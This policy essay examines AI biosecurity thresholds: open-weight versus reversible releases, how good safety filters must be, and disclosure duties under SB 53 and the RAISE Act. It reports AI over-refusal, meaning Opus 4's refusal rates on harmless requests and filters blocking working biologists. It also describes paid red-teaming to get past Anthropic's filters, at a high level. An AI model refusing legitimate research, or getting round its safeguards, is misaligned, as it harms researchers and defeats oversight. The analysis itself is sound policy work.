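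The plan depends on being able to reverse a release. In the invented world with 100 expected deaths a year without AI, a model with an uplift ratio of 3 adds 200 a year. If the results of the next trial arrive six months after the release and the company then fixes the problem, the release adds 100 expected deaths in total. If the company has published the model's weights and people keep using them for five years, the release adds 1,000.

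This also changes the decision rule, because a loss ten times as large, with the same burden of acting, lowers the cutoff from 5% to 0.5%. Sonnet 4 would be far above that cutoff on the half-width reading and right at it on the standard-deviation reading. So a result that was barely good enough for a model on Anthropic's own servers would not have been good enough for an open-weight release like gpt-oss.

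Righetti adds that six months may be too long even for a reversible release if the stakes are high enough. One possible answer is a continuous trial, which recruits new participants as new models come out.

Safeguards also take time to build, probably months for the filters now in use. Righetti therefore recommends that companies start building them well before a trial shows they are needed. This calls for two thresholds, a lower one at which a company starts building safeguards and a higher one at which they must work reliably. Anthropic's preparations for Opus 4 roughly followed this pattern.

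### The cost of false alarms

Adding safeguards whenever danger can't be ruled out has a downside, because filters also block legitimate questions, and the people most affected are those who work on disease. Suppose biologists and students ask a model a million questions a day and would-be attackers ask ten. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones will block about 5,000 legitimate questions a day, which is more than 99% of everything it blocks.

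The filter may still be justified despite these numbers, because a blocked question usually just delays a researcher, while a successful attack could kill thousands. But the delays add up, and some vaccines and treatments arrive later as a result. A company that lowers its thresholds to be safe has to count this harm as part of C.

Anthropic calls false positives inevitable and tries to limit them by blocking only a narrow range of content. It also exempts organisations from some filters after checking that they are legitimate and secure and have followed its rules in the past, and it monitors how they use the exemption. This probably works well for a large laboratory, but a student or a small research group in a poor country will find it harder to qualify.

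Anthropic reported that Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.23% for Sonnet 4 and 0.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave a separate result for Opus 4 with the ASL-3 filters on harmful requests, but not on harmless ones. The 0.07% therefore seems to measure refusals by the model itself, and it covers many subjects besides biology. To weigh the filters' drawbacks, outsiders would need to know how often they block working biologists.

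Righetti expects that adding safeguards early will reduce false alarms, because companies can use customer feedback to refine the filters. This is a reason to add safeguards while the danger is uncertain and a company can still experiment.

### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Since 2025, the leading companies have increasingly argued that safeguards make their models safe, regardless of what the models can do. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says that once it has protections in place for a threshold, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing". According to GovAI, Anthropic now promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, but presents some of its former commitments as industry-wide recommendations.

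This approach makes sense when the safeguards are already on, since a company gains little by arguing over whether it needed them. But it still needs to know how much uplift the model gives, because that determines how good the safeguards have to be. If a share *b* of attackers get past them and have an uplift ratio of U, while the rest do no better than without the model, the average ratio is

1 + b × (U − 1).

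The table shows the largest share that can get through if the average has to stay at or below 2.8.

| Uplift ratio without safeguards | Largest share of attackers who can get through |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 4% |

Poor filters are enough for a model barely over the margin, but a model with a ratio of 50 needs filters that stop 96% of attackers. A company that knows only that its model has crossed the threshold can't tell how good its filters need to be. The calculation also treats all attackers alike, although the most skilled are probably the most likely to get past the filters and to succeed afterwards. However, Anthropic found that some methods of getting around its filters made the model much less capable.

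The evidence a company needs also changes. It can measure U with an uplift trial, but to find *b* it needs people who try hard to defeat the safeguards. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for methods that would reliably get past its filters. They and other testers found a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. Such a search can show that the filters are hard to beat, but it can't show what share of real attackers would fail. Theft is a separate weakness, because a thief can run the model without the filters.

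### What the law requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, which must include how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of such risks. The Act lets companies choose their own thresholds and doesn't require numerical ones, so a framework could comply without defining "meaningful" or "significantly".

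SB 53 is more demanding about changes. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance document, and the legal duty applies to that document. The company could therefore make a change like its rewording of CB-2 in its better-known voluntary policy without necessarily having to justify it under the Act.

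In May, OpenAI (2026) also published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's decisions and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Readers therefore have to follow two documents to know whether a company has moved a threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. New York amended the Act to follow California's approach closely, so its effect on thresholds should be similar. Both laws make it easier to catch a company that breaks its own published rules or changes them without explanation, but neither would have settled whether 2.8 was the right threshold for Sonnet 4 or required Anthropic to explain what "±" meant.
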